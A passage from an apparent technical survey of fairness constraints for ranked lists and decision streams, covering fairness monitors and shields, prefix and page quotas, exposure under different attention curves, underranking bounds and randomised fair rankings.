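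The first few decisions can easily cause false alarms. If the first man is accepted and the first woman is rejected, their groups' rates are 100% and 0%. Baumeister and colleagues therefore mix the observed results with a prior estimate:

```
estimate = (accepted + prior × confidence) / (applicants + confidence)
```

With a prior of 0.5 and a confidence of 24, the estimates after those two decisions are 52% and 48%, a gap well below the threshold of ten percentage points. The prior matters less as more applicants arrive.

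In a simulation with these settings, a fair system that accepted half of all applicants triggered no alarms. An unfair system that accepted 50% of men and 20% of women triggered constant alarms from about the 85th time step. The decisions made before then still stood, which is the main drawback of monitoring alone.

The settings strongly affect how well the monitor separates good systems from bad ones. Baumeister and colleagues simulated 2,000 rounds of university admissions with 100 applicants each, for several selection methods. Random selection caused 187 times as many alarms as a method that balanced acceptance rates between men and women when the confidence was 80, but only about six times as many when it was 30.

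They also replayed the COMPAS data from Florida, this time comparing error rates for black and white defendants. It takes two years to establish that someone has not reoffended, so the monitor could not assess false alarms by COMPAS before then. The gap exceeded the threshold less than a month after those results started to arrive.

A monitor's results can depend on the period it covers. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that calculates rates over either the whole history or a recent stretch of time, and applies it to the reports that online platforms must file under EU law about their moderation decisions. In the Google Play Store's reports for December 2025, more than 90% of decisions on Italian and English content were automated throughout the month. For German content, the daily figure often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. A monthly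 average would have hidden this pattern, much as a count over a whole list can hide an unbalanced page.

A monitor can always report what a system has done so far, but it needs assumptions about the system to predict what it will do next (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner 2025, *Algorithmic Fairness*). To measure a group's share to date, the monitor stores one number and updates it after each item. But if a feed has shown nobody from a group in its first 1,000 items, no monitor can rule out, without assumptions, that the feed will show only that group from then on. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) assumes that the system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its monitors can then give each estimate a margin of error, which shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

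### Enforcing a share over time

Some systems must decide on each item as it arrives and can't rearrange a window afterwards. Stoyanovich, Yang and Jagadish studied this problem in *Online Set Selection with Fairness and Diversity Constraints* before Ghosh and colleagues, who describe their own work as the first on group fairness in streams. Stoyanovich and colleagues choose a set of items, so their constraints limit how many come from each group but not where they appear.

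Another option is to set targets for a whole session. *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation* (2025) calculates each producer group's share of all items recommended across many users and compares it with the group's target. The paper describes an exact match as unrealistic. A session target can be met even if one group fills the early recommendations and another fills the late ones.

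In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) enforce fairness at regular intervals with a "shield", a program that can overrule each decision before it takes effect. The shield interferes as little as it can while ensuring that the groups' acceptance rates differ by no more than a set limit at the end of each period. The tested classifiers broke this limit 44% of the time without a shield and never with one.

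Decisions can be fair within each period but unfair overall. Suppose the first period has one applicant from group *a* and 49 from group *b*, all rejected, and the second has 49 from *a* and one from *b*, all accepted. The groups have equal acceptance rates within each period, but over both periods 98% of group *a* and 2% of group *b* are accepted.

Cano and colleagues show that this can't happen if each group's rate stays between fixed limits in every period. If a group's rate is between 20% and 40% in every period, it is between 20% and 40% overall. The same reasoning applies to blocks in a stream. In the example above, the rounded limits allow group C to stay at 20% forever but not to fall any lower.

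One remedy for both problems is to carry past shortfalls forward. In ten consecutive periods of 50 decisions, a shield that started afresh each period kept the acceptance rates within the limit in 96% of cases, while one that took earlier decisions into account did so in every case.

For a feed, the simplest way to carry shortfalls forward is a rule from the 2025 paper by Cano and colleagues. If the group's share so far is at or below the target, the next item comes from the group, and otherwise it comes from outside the group. With a 30% target, the group gets places 1, 5, 8, 11, 15, 18 and so on.

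This rule also solves the rounding problem, at least for one group against everyone else. After every place, the group's count is less than 0.3 below its exact share and at most 0.7 above it, so the difference between count and share changes by less than one between any two points in the stream. Every run of consecutive items, of any length, therefore contains the group's exact share of that run, rounded up or down. A run of five has one or two of the group's items, a run of ten has three, and a run of 15 has four or five.

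The rule assumes that an item from the group is always available, and it ignores how good the items are. It also works badly if it starts late. Suppose a feed has already shown 1,000 items, and 200 of them came from the group instead of 300. The rule would give the group the next 143 places in a row. Limiting the group to two of every five items would prevent this, but the feed would then have to show 1,000 more items before the group caught up.

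*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a gentler correction, a shield that overrules decisions at random and more often as the group's running share moves away from the target. With a 50% target, one of its formulas sets the probability at 4 × (share − 0.5)². If the group's share is 60%, the shield overrules 4% of the decisions that would raise it further. This rises to 16% at a share of 70% and 64% at a share of 90%.

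A gentle correction may not reach the target. If the original system chooses the group 65% of the time, this formula lets the share settle at about 61.5%. To hold the share at 50%, the shield would have to keep overruling 23% of the decisions in the group's favour, or 15% of all decisions, even after the share reaches 50%. Cano and colleagues prove that a suitable formula always brings the long-run share to the chosen value. In the short run, they can guarantee only that the share is likely to stay within the permitted range.

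A running share also becomes less sensitive as the stream gets longer. After 10,000 items, a run of 25 from the same group changes it by at most a quarter of a percentage point. A shield that checks only this average would barely respond, even if those 25 items filled five pages, so a platform that uses one still needs a block or window limit to protect each page.

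## How much exposure does each constraint guarantee?

Reserving 30% of a list's places for a group does not guarantee the group 30% of readers' attention. In the 20-place example lists, the proportional minimum at every prefix can leave the protected group with 20% of the attention if readers tend to stop early. Reserving three places on each page can leave it with less than 12%, and reserving six places anywhere in the list can leave it with about 3%.

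Each position in a ranked list has an attention weight, which represents the share of readers who look at it. A group's exposure is the sum of the weights of its positions, and its share of exposure is that sum divided by the total for the whole list.

### Two attention curves

The most common attention curve gives place *i* a weight of 1/log₂(1 + *i*), the same discount as in discounted cumulative gain. Zehlike and colleagues note in their survey that the base of the logarithm is a choice. The choice does not affect exposure shares, because changing the base multiplies every weight by the same factor.

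The second curve is steeper. Each position gets four-fifths of the weight of the one above it, as if a fifth of the remaining readers stopped reading after each result.

| Curve | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 5 | Place 10 | Place 20 | Sum of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 7.04 |
| Steep | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 4.94 |

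The sum of the weights is the average number of places a reader looks at, which is about seven on the logarithmic curve and five on the steep one. The curves are fairly close for the first five places. After that, the steep curve drops almost to zero, while the logarithmic one levels off, with 23% of readers still reading at place 20.

Sapiezynski and colleagues consider the logarithmic curve unrealistic because it gives too much weight to low ranks. In a list of 1,000 results, the last ten together get as much weight as the first result alone. Even in a list of 20, the last five together outweigh the first result. The curve also can't be adjusted for how far people read, although they read much further in a recruiter's search than in a web search.

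### Why prefix counts determine exposure

There are two ways to calculate a group's exposure. One is to add up the weights of its places. The other is to sort readers by where they stop and count how many of the group's items each reader has seen. If the weights never rise, the drop in weight from one place to the next is the share of readers who stop between them. Let *v*(*i*) be the weight of place *i* and C(*i*) the group's count in the first *i* places. In a list of 20:

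```
exposure = (v(1) − v(2)) × C(1) + (v(2) − v(3)) × C(2) + ...
           + (v(19) − v(20)) × C(19) + v(20) × C(20)
```

Suppose a list has four places, with protected items at places 2 and 4, and attention follows the steep curve. The weights at those two places add up to 0.8 + 0.512 = 1.312. Averaging the number of protected items each reader sees gives the same total. The 20% of readers who stop after place 1 see none. The 16% who stop after place 2 and the 12.8% who stop after place 3 see one each. The remaining 51.2% reach the end and see both. The average is therefore 0.16 + 0.128 + 1.024 = 1.312.

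Summation by parts shows that a group's exposure is a weighted sum of its prefix counts. None of the weights is negative as long as attention never increases down the list, so a higher count in any prefix cannot reduce the group's exposure.

List A has exactly the proportional minimum of protected items in every prefix. Any other list that meets the minimum has at least as many in every prefix, so it gives the group at least as much exposure, whatever the exposure curve. The same reasoning applies to any table of minimums, including the hand-set ones that Celis and colleagues allow: the list that only just meets every minimum gives the group the least exposure of any list that satisfies the table.

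No weaker rule gives the same guarantee. Suppose a rule allows fewer protected items than the proportional minimum in the first seven places, as a page rule does with List B. If every reader looks at exactly seven results, the group's exposure depends only on how many of those places it holds. The group holds two of them in List A and none in List B.

### The least each rule can give

The table shows the worst list that each rule allows over 20 places with a 30% target, and the share of exposure that list gives the protected group.

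| Rule | Places in the worst list | Logarithmic curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional minimum at every prefix | 4, 7, 10, 14, 17, 20 (List A) | 25.2% | 20.4% |
| Three on each page, or in every ten consecutive places | 8, 9, 10, 18, 19, 20 (List B) | 22.7% | 11.5% |
| FA*IR, uncorrected, α = 0.1 | 7, 12, 16 (List D) | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| FA*IR, corrected, α = 0.1 | 8, 14, 19 | 11.4% | 5.7% |
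| Six anywhere in the top 20 | 15 to 20 | 20.3% | 3.3% |

On the logarithmic curve, the rules that require six items guarantee similar exposure, and even putting all six at the bottom gives the group 20% of the exposure. FA*IR looks weakest because it requires only three items. On the steep curve, the page rule guarantees little more than half as much exposure as the prefix rule, and FA*IR's three items in the middle of the list receive more exposure than six at the bottom. Someone who compared the rules only on the logarithmic curve could conclude that the items' positions hardly matter.

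A page rule guarantees the full 30% only if attention is flat within each page. The group then gets 30% of each page's attention, however much attention drops between pages. If attention falls within a page, the three protected items may be at the bottom, where they get less than 30% of that page's attention. On the logarithmic curve, the last three places get 20% of the first page's attention and 28% of the second's. On the steep curve, they get 11.5% on both pages.

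List A also falls short of 30%, because the proportional minimum rounds down and requires nothing in the first three places. On the logarithmic curve 57% of readers stop before place 4 and see no protected items in List A, compared with 49% on the steep curve. At other prefixes the list is short by the amount rounded off, which is never more than 0.9 of an item. The loss therefore matters less the further people read, and it disappears if everyone reads to the end.

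Rounding up instead of down would solve this. The group would then need one item by place 1, two by place 4, three by place 7, four by place 11 and so on, which are the places it holds in List E. This rule guarantees the group at least 30% of the exposure on every curve that never rises.

It also always gives first place to the protected group. Any rule that guarantees a group its target share of attention on every curve must do this, because the curve might put all the attention on first place. Two groups can't both have first place, so no single list can guarantee every group its target share on every curve.

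### The most each rule can give

Rules also differ in how far they let the group exceed the target. These are the lists most favourable to the group when it has six items.

| Rule | Places in the best list | Logarithmic curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional minimum and maximum at every prefix | 1, 4, 7, 11, 14, 17 (List E) | 36.1% | 39.8% |
| Exactly three on each page | 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13 | 41.8% | 54.7% |
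| Exactly six in the top 20 | 1 to 6 (List C) | 46.9% | 74.6% |

A rule that sets only a minimum allows List C and also lists with more than six protected items, so it does not cap the group's exposure. The two-sided prefix rule has the narrowest range, but it still lets the group's share on the steep curve nearly double, from 20.4% to 39.8%, when every protected item moves up three places. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) makes the general point that groups can have balanced proportions in a list and still be unequally visible.

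### Constraining exposure directly

An alternative to counting items is to choose an attention curve and constrain exposure directly. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, argue for this with an example of six job applicants, where relevance is the share of employers who would find an applicant relevant. Three men have a relevance of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorted by relevance, the men come first and get 64.5% of the exposure on the logarithmic curve, although the average gap in relevance is only 0.03. Singh and Joachims describe the women as getting 30% less exposure, which is roughly the gap between the two shares in percentage points. On average, each woman gets about 45% less exposure than each man.

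They propose three rules:

- **Demographic parity** gives both groups the same average exposure per member.
- **Disparate treatment** makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance.
- **Disparate impact** makes each group's expected click rate proportional to its average relevance, where the click rate depends on both exposure and relevance.

Demographic parity comes closest to setting a fixed target share. If 30% of the items in a list are protected, equal average exposure per item gives the group 30% of the exposure. In List A, the average protected item gets 79% as much exposure as the average other item under the logarithmic curve, so List A fails demographic parity.

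The other two rules take merit into account, unlike a counting rule. In a slightly different version of the example, the men get 1.75 times as much exposure as the women relative to their relevance, and the disparate treatment rule reduces this ratio to 1. Demographic parity produces the same ranking whether the women are nearly as relevant as the men or almost irrelevant. In the first case, it lowers discounted cumulative gain by only 0.4%, but in the second, about every other result is useless to the employer.

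A single list usually can't satisfy such a rule exactly, so Singh and Joachims use randomisation. Their method works as follows:

1. For every applicant and every place, choose the probability that the applicant gets that place. Each applicant's probabilities must add up to one, and so must each place's.
2. Among all such tables of probabilities, find the one with the highest expected quality that satisfies the exposure rule. Quality and exposure are both weighted sums of the probabilities, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.
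3. Split the table into a mixture of ordinary rankings, which is always possible.
4. Pick one of these rankings at random for each user, with the probability that the mixture assigns to it.

*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) spreads attention over a series of rankings, aiming to give each person attention in proportion to their relevance. A single ranking can't achieve this because two equally relevant people can't share a place. The method tracks the gap between the attention each person has received and the amount their relevance entitles them to. For each new search, it reorders the list to reduce these gaps while keeping the list's quality above a set minimum. If every individual gets a proportional share, so does every group.

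One of their two attention curves puts all the attention on place 1, as when a ride-hailing app offers a single driver. The other halves the weight at each place and stops after place 5. On the second curve, the protected group gets 6% of the exposure in List A and 58% in List E, although both lists meet the two-sided prefix rule. The group gets no exposure in Lists B and D.

Averaging exposure across rankings can also be better for users. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) proves that imposing exposure rules on every ranking can drastically reduce users' satisfaction, even when the best rankings already meet those rules on average. Suppose half of a music service's listeners want only jazz and the other half only folk. If all listeners get their favourite music first, both genres have equal exposure overall. Requiring equal exposure in every list would push folk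 songs up the jazz listeners' lists, and a prefix minimum for each genre would do the same.

### What an average does not guarantee

Exposure rules that hold on average guarantee little about any one list. On the steep curve, a site could show List C to 37% of visitors and show the other 63% a list with all six protected items in places 15 to 20. The group's average exposure would be about 30%, but most visitors would see no protected items unless they read past place 14.

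Singh and Joachims state that their rankings satisfy the rules only in expectation. They also recommend tying the random choice to the user's identity, so that people who repeat a search see the same ranking. This makes the site easier to use, but an employer who happens to get a ranking with the women at the bottom will see it every time they repeat the search.

Averaging over time also takes many searches. In a simulation with 100 equally relevant people and all the attention on place 1, Biega and colleagues' method gave everyone the top place once every 100 rankings. In their tests on Airbnb listings, which treated the overall review score as relevance, unfairness came close to zero once per cycle, and each cycle took as many rankings as there were listings (1,728 for Geneva). When they ranked people who had answered questions on the StackExchange websites, each person appeared in relatively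 few lists, so balancing attention took longer. If an employer searches only once to fill a job, there are no later searches to make up for unequal attention in the first.

*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) compares the difference between two groups' exposure with the ratio between them. If a coin toss decides which of two candidates, one from each group, comes first, the average difference is zero, but the average ratio is 1.11, which wrongly suggests a bias. Anyone reporting a ratio should therefore average each group's exposure over all the rankings before dividing.

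Averages and guarantees for single lists are compatible. At a 30% target, a site can draw one of these ten patterns at random and use it on every page of ten:

```
places held by the protected group on each page

4 7 10     3 7 10     3 6 10     3 6 9     2 6 9
2 5 9      2 5 8      1 5 8      1 4 8     1 4 7
```

The first pattern gives List A and the last gives List E. Each place appears in exactly three of the ten patterns, so it goes to the protected group 30% of the time. The group's average exposure is therefore exactly 30% on any curve, even one that rises. Each list also meets the two-sided prefix rule and has three protected items on every page. However, the lottery does not use scores, so it may pick a pattern that suits the candidates badly.

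More general methods exist. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) draws random rankings that each satisfy the group bounds, and offers a heuristic version for prefix bounds. Gorantla and colleagues' 2023 sampling method also guarantees the group's share in every list, and randomizes to give individuals a fair chance of a high place. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022) describes a rule that limits each group's exposure, instead of its count, in every prefix of a single list. If every place has the same weight, this rule is an ordinary prefix maximum.

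### Depending on the right curve

The guarantee from an exposure rule depends on its attention curve. Suppose the protected items are at places 1, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20. They get 31% of the exposure on the logarithmic curve, which meets a 30% target, but 23% on the steep curve and 52% on the curve that halves at each place. A reader who looks at only the first ten results sees one protected item, but the prefix rule requires three.

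Sapiezynski and colleagues criticise prefix rules for ignoring attention, and these rules indeed don't distinguish List A from List E. But a prefix minimum can be used without knowing the attention curve, because its guarantee holds for every curve that never rises down the list. An exposure rule can be more precise, but only if someone has measured attention on the site in question.

Sapiezynski and colleagues propose a test for auditors who don't know the attention curve. It considers curves that fall by a constant percentage at each position and checks whether any plausible one would give the groups fair exposure. A small study can narrow the range of plausible curves. For example, if 16 users read 27 results on average, with a standard deviation of 12, the true average is probably between 21 and 33.

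Of 412 lists of at least 100 candidates from a résumé search engine, 8% failed the test when the limit was one standard error, because no curve brought the exposure of men and women that close to their shares of the list. With a limit of two standard errors, every list passed. The lists under-represented women more often than men for every tested curve in which the average recruiter reads between 10% and 50% of a list. The test can therefore show that a list is unfair on every plausible curve, but passing it means only that some curve would make the list fair.

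Even a measured curve may not fit every list. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) describes items that stand out visually and draw more attention than their position suggests. Its method treats the exposure in such lists as unknown and tries to show those lists less often. Reordering can also change how people read, and the operator then has to measure the curve again.

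### How attention falls in feeds

Measured curves differ greatly, partly because participants were given different tasks. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts. They rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions, so differences between positions did not come from the posts. The odds of someone choosing to read a post were about 40% lower in positions 6 to 10 than at the top, or 6.6% lower per position. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices.

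If this gentle decline continued at the same rate for 20 places and the odds were a fair measure of attention, the protected group would get 27% of the exposure in List A and 23% in List B, close to the logarithmic figures. But the participants had to choose one to three posts from a short list, while someone scrolling through a real feed can leave after the second post.

*Paper Skygest* (2026) reports strong position effects in a real feed that recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky. It measures how often users liked or reposted posts, grouped by the highest position at which each post appeared to them. Some of the effect may arise because better recommendations were placed nearer the top.

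Simulations can produce much steeper curves. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), AI agents simulating social media users engaged with 85% of ordinary posts at the top of the feed and 0.7% of those from the eleventh place down. The first three places received 70% of all actions, and List A has no protected items there. Real users may behave differently.

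Audits still often assume an exposure curve. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026), which compares the exposure of identical posts by different authors on Bluesky, gives place *i* a weight of 1/*i*. Place 15 then counts for 7% as much as the first place, compared with 25% on the logarithmic curve. With the 1/*i* weights, the group gets 19% of the exposure in List A and 14% in List B.

### Search pages and places where attention rises

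The guarantee for prefix rules assumes that attention never increases further down the list, but clicks sometimes do. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite a finding that the last result on a page gets more clicks than the one before it. In *AllSERP*, Edmonds (2026) analysed 2,776 eye-tracked searches on real Google pages. When everything in the main column was counted, including advertisements, the first slot received the final click 18.5% of the time and the second 23.3%.

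If exposure means clicks and the second slot gets more clicks than the first, moving a protected item from the second slot to the first reduces the group's exposure, although no prefix count falls. The weight on C(1) in the summation formula is then negative.

The rise may have little to do with what people see. A row of advertisements appeared at the top of 57% of the pages. People looked at 99.7% of these rows, but the rows received only 10% of the clicks. Among ordinary results alone, the first had a click rate of 37.4%. A prefix rule that counts only ordinary results therefore seems safer than one that also counts advertisements. Results laid out horizontally need separate measurements. In advertisement rows with four cards, the cards received 29%, 22%, 22% and 27% of the clicks, from left to right, based on only 159 clicks.

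Google now often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 people using simulations of such pages. Attention still concentrated at the top left, and people read the ordinary results as usual, but they engaged significantly more with the summary. On average, 44% of the page was visible without scrolling.

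*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after controlling for query type and differences between users, but the study was observational, so it can't show that AI Overviews caused it.

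A drop like this can leave every group's share of exposure unchanged. If every result loses half its readers, a group with 25% of the exposure still has 25%, but half as many people see its items. Constraints on shares would not reveal the loss.

### AI-written answers

When a language model writes an answer from search results, exposure has two stages. First, the model receives a ranked list of sources and selects which to use. Then a person reads the answer and perhaps follows a citation.

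Position in a ranked list also affects which sources a language model cites. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six language models pairs of documents that differed in one respect, such as whether they mentioned a price, and recorded which document each model cited first. They alternated the order of the documents to separate the effect of position from the effect of content. Over 252,000 trials, position in the list and relevance to the topic had the largest effects. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found, in controlled experiments with real questions and sources, that position inflates ChatGPT's preference for its top-ranked sources.

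*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) examined answers from interfaces to DeepSeek and Tencent Yuanbao that mark each citation in the text. The first source cited accounted for 25.5% of the citations on average, and 39.3% of the listed sources did not appear in the text. Sources that do appear may still get few clicks. In the study by Chapekis and colleagues, people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits.

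A prefix minimum on a model's input list guarantees a group places in that list but not in the answer. A site that wants to guarantee that readers see the group has to apply the rule to the citations in the finished answer. Citation lists are often short, and with a 30% target, the proportional minimum doesn't require any of the first three citations to come from the group.

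## Who is moved down, and how much quality does the list lose?

Whenever a rule moves a protected item up a list, at least one other item moves down. Gorantla and colleagues measure the worst of these moves with underranking, the largest ratio of any item's new rank to its original rank. If the item in 4th place ends up in 11th, the underranking is at least 11/4, or 2.75. If nothing moves down, it is 1.

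In underranking, a fall from 1st to 2nd counts as much as a fall from 50th to 100th, which makes some sense when attention drops quickly at the top. Underranking also limits how many of the best items leave the top of the list. If it is 2, at least five of the original top ten are still in the top ten. A high score for overall quality, such as NDCG, does not guarantee this. Gorantla and colleagues construct two reordered lists, and the one with the higher NDCG has the worse underranking.

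### How far someone has to fall

Some falls are unavoidable, whichever algorithm builds the list. Gorantla and colleagues prove this for rules on separate blocks, such as pages, and the argument has four steps:

1. For each group, find the largest share of a block that the rule allows. This is the group's own maximum or whatever remains once every other group has its minimum, whichever is smaller. Call this share *a*.
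2. Suppose the best *n* items all belong to that group. The last of them starts at place *n*.
3. No block can hold more than the share *a* of these items, so they need about *n*/*a* places.
4. The last of them therefore ends up near place *n*/*a*, which is 1/*a* times its original rank.

The original ranking could favour any group, so the worst case comes from the group with the smallest *a*.

With a 30% target and pages of ten, who is moved down depends on whether the rule sets a maximum. Suppose every page must have exactly three protected items, and the protected items are the best in the list. The 4th-best item then moves to page two, at place 11 or lower. The 10th-best falls to place 31 or lower, and the 100th-best to place 331 or lower. The ratio of new place to original place approaches 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

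If the rule sets only a minimum of three, these items can all stay where they are. The other group's items move down when they are the best, because that group can have at most seven places on each page. Its 8th-best item then falls to place 11 or lower, and the factor approaches 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

| Rule for each page of ten | Underranking if the protected items are best | Underranking if the other items are best |
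|---|---|---|
| At least three protected items | 1 | 1.43 |
| Exactly three protected items | 3.33 | 1.43 |

A maximum can therefore harm the group the rule was meant to help. The same problem occurs under a prefix rule with List C, where the six best items are all protected. The best reordering of List C that the two-sided proportional rule allows is List E, in which the sixth item falls from place 6 to place 17.

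With more groups, members of the smallest one can fall the furthest. If three groups must have exactly 50%, 30% and 20% of each page, a strong member of the smallest group can fall to five times their original rank. If a group is capped at 5%, a strong member can fall to 20 times theirs.

A proportional prefix minimum disadvantages the other group no more than a page minimum does, as long as the algorithm moves a protected item up only when the minimum requires it. At a 30% target, these forced moves fill at most 30% of the places above an unprotected item, so its new position number is less than 1.43 times its original one.

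### Spreading the items out and filling the gaps

Gorantla and colleagues' algorithm leaves gaps in the original ranking and then fills them. Suppose 14 unprotected items rank above six protected ones, and each page of ten must include at least three protected items. No group is then guaranteed more than seven places on a page.

1. Put the first seven items at the top of page one, the next seven at the top of page two, and so on. This leaves three gaps on each page and moves no item down by a factor of more than 10/7.
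2. Go through the gaps from the top. Fill each one with the highest-ranked later item from a group that is still short of its minimum on that page. If no group is short, use the highest-ranked later item whose group is below its maximum.
3. If gaps remain because a group has run out of items, close them by moving the later items up.

```
original   . . . . . . . . . .   . . . . P P P P P P
spread     . . . . . . . _ _ _   . . . . . . . _ _ _   P P P P P P
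filled     . . . . . . . P P P   . . . . . . . P P P
```

Only the first step moves items down, so the underranking is at most 10/7, or about 1.43. This matches the lower bound, so no algorithm can guarantee a smaller underranking for every ranking. In the example, the largest fall is from place 8 to place 11.

The result is List B, which is the worst order a page rule allows for readers who start at the top. The algorithm limits how far anyone moves down the list, but not how far a reader must read to reach the first protected item.

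For windows, the algorithm meets the group limits only approximately, and it can move items further down than it does for blocks. If the protected group is allowed 20% to 40% of the places and everyone else 60% to 80%, the underranking is at most 2.5 with blocks and about 3.2 with windows.

Gorantla and colleagues tested the algorithm on the German credit data and on COMPAS, where they ranked the people least likely to reoffend at the top. Women made up 19% of the COMPAS data but a smaller share of the top places. As the required share of women rose from 4% to 39%, underranking got worse. The same trade-off between representation and underranking appeared for African Americans, younger borrowers, and three age groups at once.

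The experiments compared the new algorithm with FA*IR and with an exact method by Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), which finds the highest-quality list that meets a minimum at every prefix. The exact method gave the protected groups about the same share of places as the new algorithm, but its underranking was worse. FA*IR had similar underranking in most tests but gave the groups fewer places. For a list of 1,000, the new algorithm took 1.8 seconds, FA*IR 3.5 and the exact method 301.

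Part of the difference from the exact method arises because Gorantla and colleagues rounded its minimums up, which made its rule stricter. Rounding up always gives first place to the protected group. If the best-scoring person is not in that group, they fall to 2nd, and the underranking is already 2. With a target of 55%, the share of African Americans in the data, the first two places are reserved and the underranking rises to 3.

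They also reversed the rankings, which put too many members of the protected groups at the top, and set maximums instead of minimums. Meeting these maximums made the underranking worse too, but this time the people moved down were members of the protected groups.

### Losses within a group

If each person belongs to only one group, the algorithms described so far choose each group's best members first. They may not when people belong to several groups. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) gives an example with 12 candidates for a committee of four, which must have two men, two women and at least one member of each race.

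| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

The committee with the highest total score is A, B, G and K, with 373 points. It includes the two best men and the two best white candidates. But it leaves out the two best women, C and D, while including women who score 90 and 86, and it leaves out the best Black and Asian candidates.

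This happens because a Black woman counts towards two minimums while taking only one place. Choosing G and K meets the minimums for women, Black candidates and Asian candidates, and leaves two places for the highest scorers. The groups with lower scores bear the loss. A committee of A, C, E and K scores 372, one point less, and includes the best man, the best woman and one of the two top-scoring Black candidates.

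Yang and colleagues propose two measures of this unfairness, both calculated separately for each group:

- The ratio measure divides the lowest score among the group's selected members by the highest score among those left out.
- The aggregate measure goes down the group's members in score order. At each selected member, it divides the total score of those selected so far by the total score of everyone so far, and it keeps the lowest result.

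A value of 1 means that the group's best members were chosen. For women, the ratio measure barely changes, from 0.90 with the first committee (86/96) to 0.91 with the second (86/95). The aggregate measure rises from 0.32 to 0.40.

The proposed solution is to raise the lowest value of any group as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. The tests set minimums at every prefix and used two datasets. One had 5,110 people from a US medical survey, ranked by how often they had used medical care, with eight racial groups and two age groups. The other had 51 computer science departments, ranked by publications and grouped by size and region.

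| Data | Total score lost to the group minimums | Further loss from balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Medical survey, top 20 to top 100 | 28% to 34% | 1% to 7% |
| Computer science departments, top 8 to top 16 | 11% to 20% | 0% to 9% |

Before balancing, some groups in the medical survey scored below 0.1 on both measures. Young people and American Indians did worst, because one young American Indian could fill two quotas. Balancing helped both groups but made white people do worse.

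The minimums reduced quality far more here than in the FA*IR experiments, where it fell by little more than 1% at most. The two results are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues add up the scores without discounting lower places and set minimums for up to ten groups at once. Visits to a doctor do not measure merit, so these results are weak evidence of how much quality a hiring list would lose under such a rule.

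### Sharing the loss by lottery

A fixed ranking always moves the same people down. In a 2023 paper on sampling fair rankings, Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of two job candidates from the same group with almost equal estimated scores. The candidate with the slightly lower score ranks below the other in every search, although the difference may be an estimation error.

A lottery can share the higher places between them. But if the group's share holds only on average, the count in the first *k* places typically varies by about the square root of *k*, or about three people on a page of ten. The method that Gorantla and colleagues propose avoids this in four steps:

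1. Set a minimum probability that each person appears on each page. A natural choice is the probability that they truly belong there, given the uncertainty in the scores.
2. Find the table of probabilities that gives the highest expected quality while meeting these minimums and, on average, the group bounds.
3. Split the table into a mixture of page assignments, which say who is on which page but not in what order. Each assignment meets the group bounds exactly.
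4. Draw one assignment at random and sort each page by score.

The third step works because a table of page assignments can always be split in this way. A table that gives each person a probability for each individual place sometimes can't be split like this, even if it meets the group bounds on average.

The guarantee of quality weakens as blocks get larger. With logarithmic attention, the expected quality is at least 81% of the best possible for blocks of two and 64% for blocks of four, and the same formula gives 45% for pages of ten. These bounds are for the worst case, in which a few people score far above everyone else. If the highest score is at most 10% above the lowest, the guarantee for pages of ten rises to 90%.

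In tests on simulated data, image search results and chess ratings, the method lost at most 6% of quality compared with other algorithms under the same rules. It met the group bounds in every draw. An earlier randomised method, adapted to include group bounds, broke strict bounds in some draws.

In *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021) randomize over rankings that all meet the group constraints, choosing the lottery that does the most for the worst-off individual. Suppose a group has eight equally good candidates for the seven places open to it on a page. A fixed ranking always excludes the same candidate, whereas a lottery can give each of them a 7 in 8 chance of a place.

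*Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* goes further and doesn't compare scores between groups at all. It needs only a ranking of the candidates within each group, and it sets three requirements for the lottery:

- The order within each group stays the same.
- Every permitted combination of group totals is equally likely.
- For given totals, every arrangement of the groups is equally likely.

Only one lottery meets all three requirements. If a list of ten must have two to four protected items, the lottery picks two, three or four with equal probability and puts them in random positions. Each position then goes to the protected group 30% of the time. Employers searching the same pool would see different lists, so the same group would not come last in all of them.

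A single draw can still be unfavourable. In the example, about 11% of the lists have no protected items in the first five places, because the bounds cover only the total. The paper warns that random rankings can be risky and opaque for one-time, high-stakes decisions. The lottery also doesn't help the two nearly equal candidates from the same group, since their order never changes.

### Do the rules sacrifice merit?

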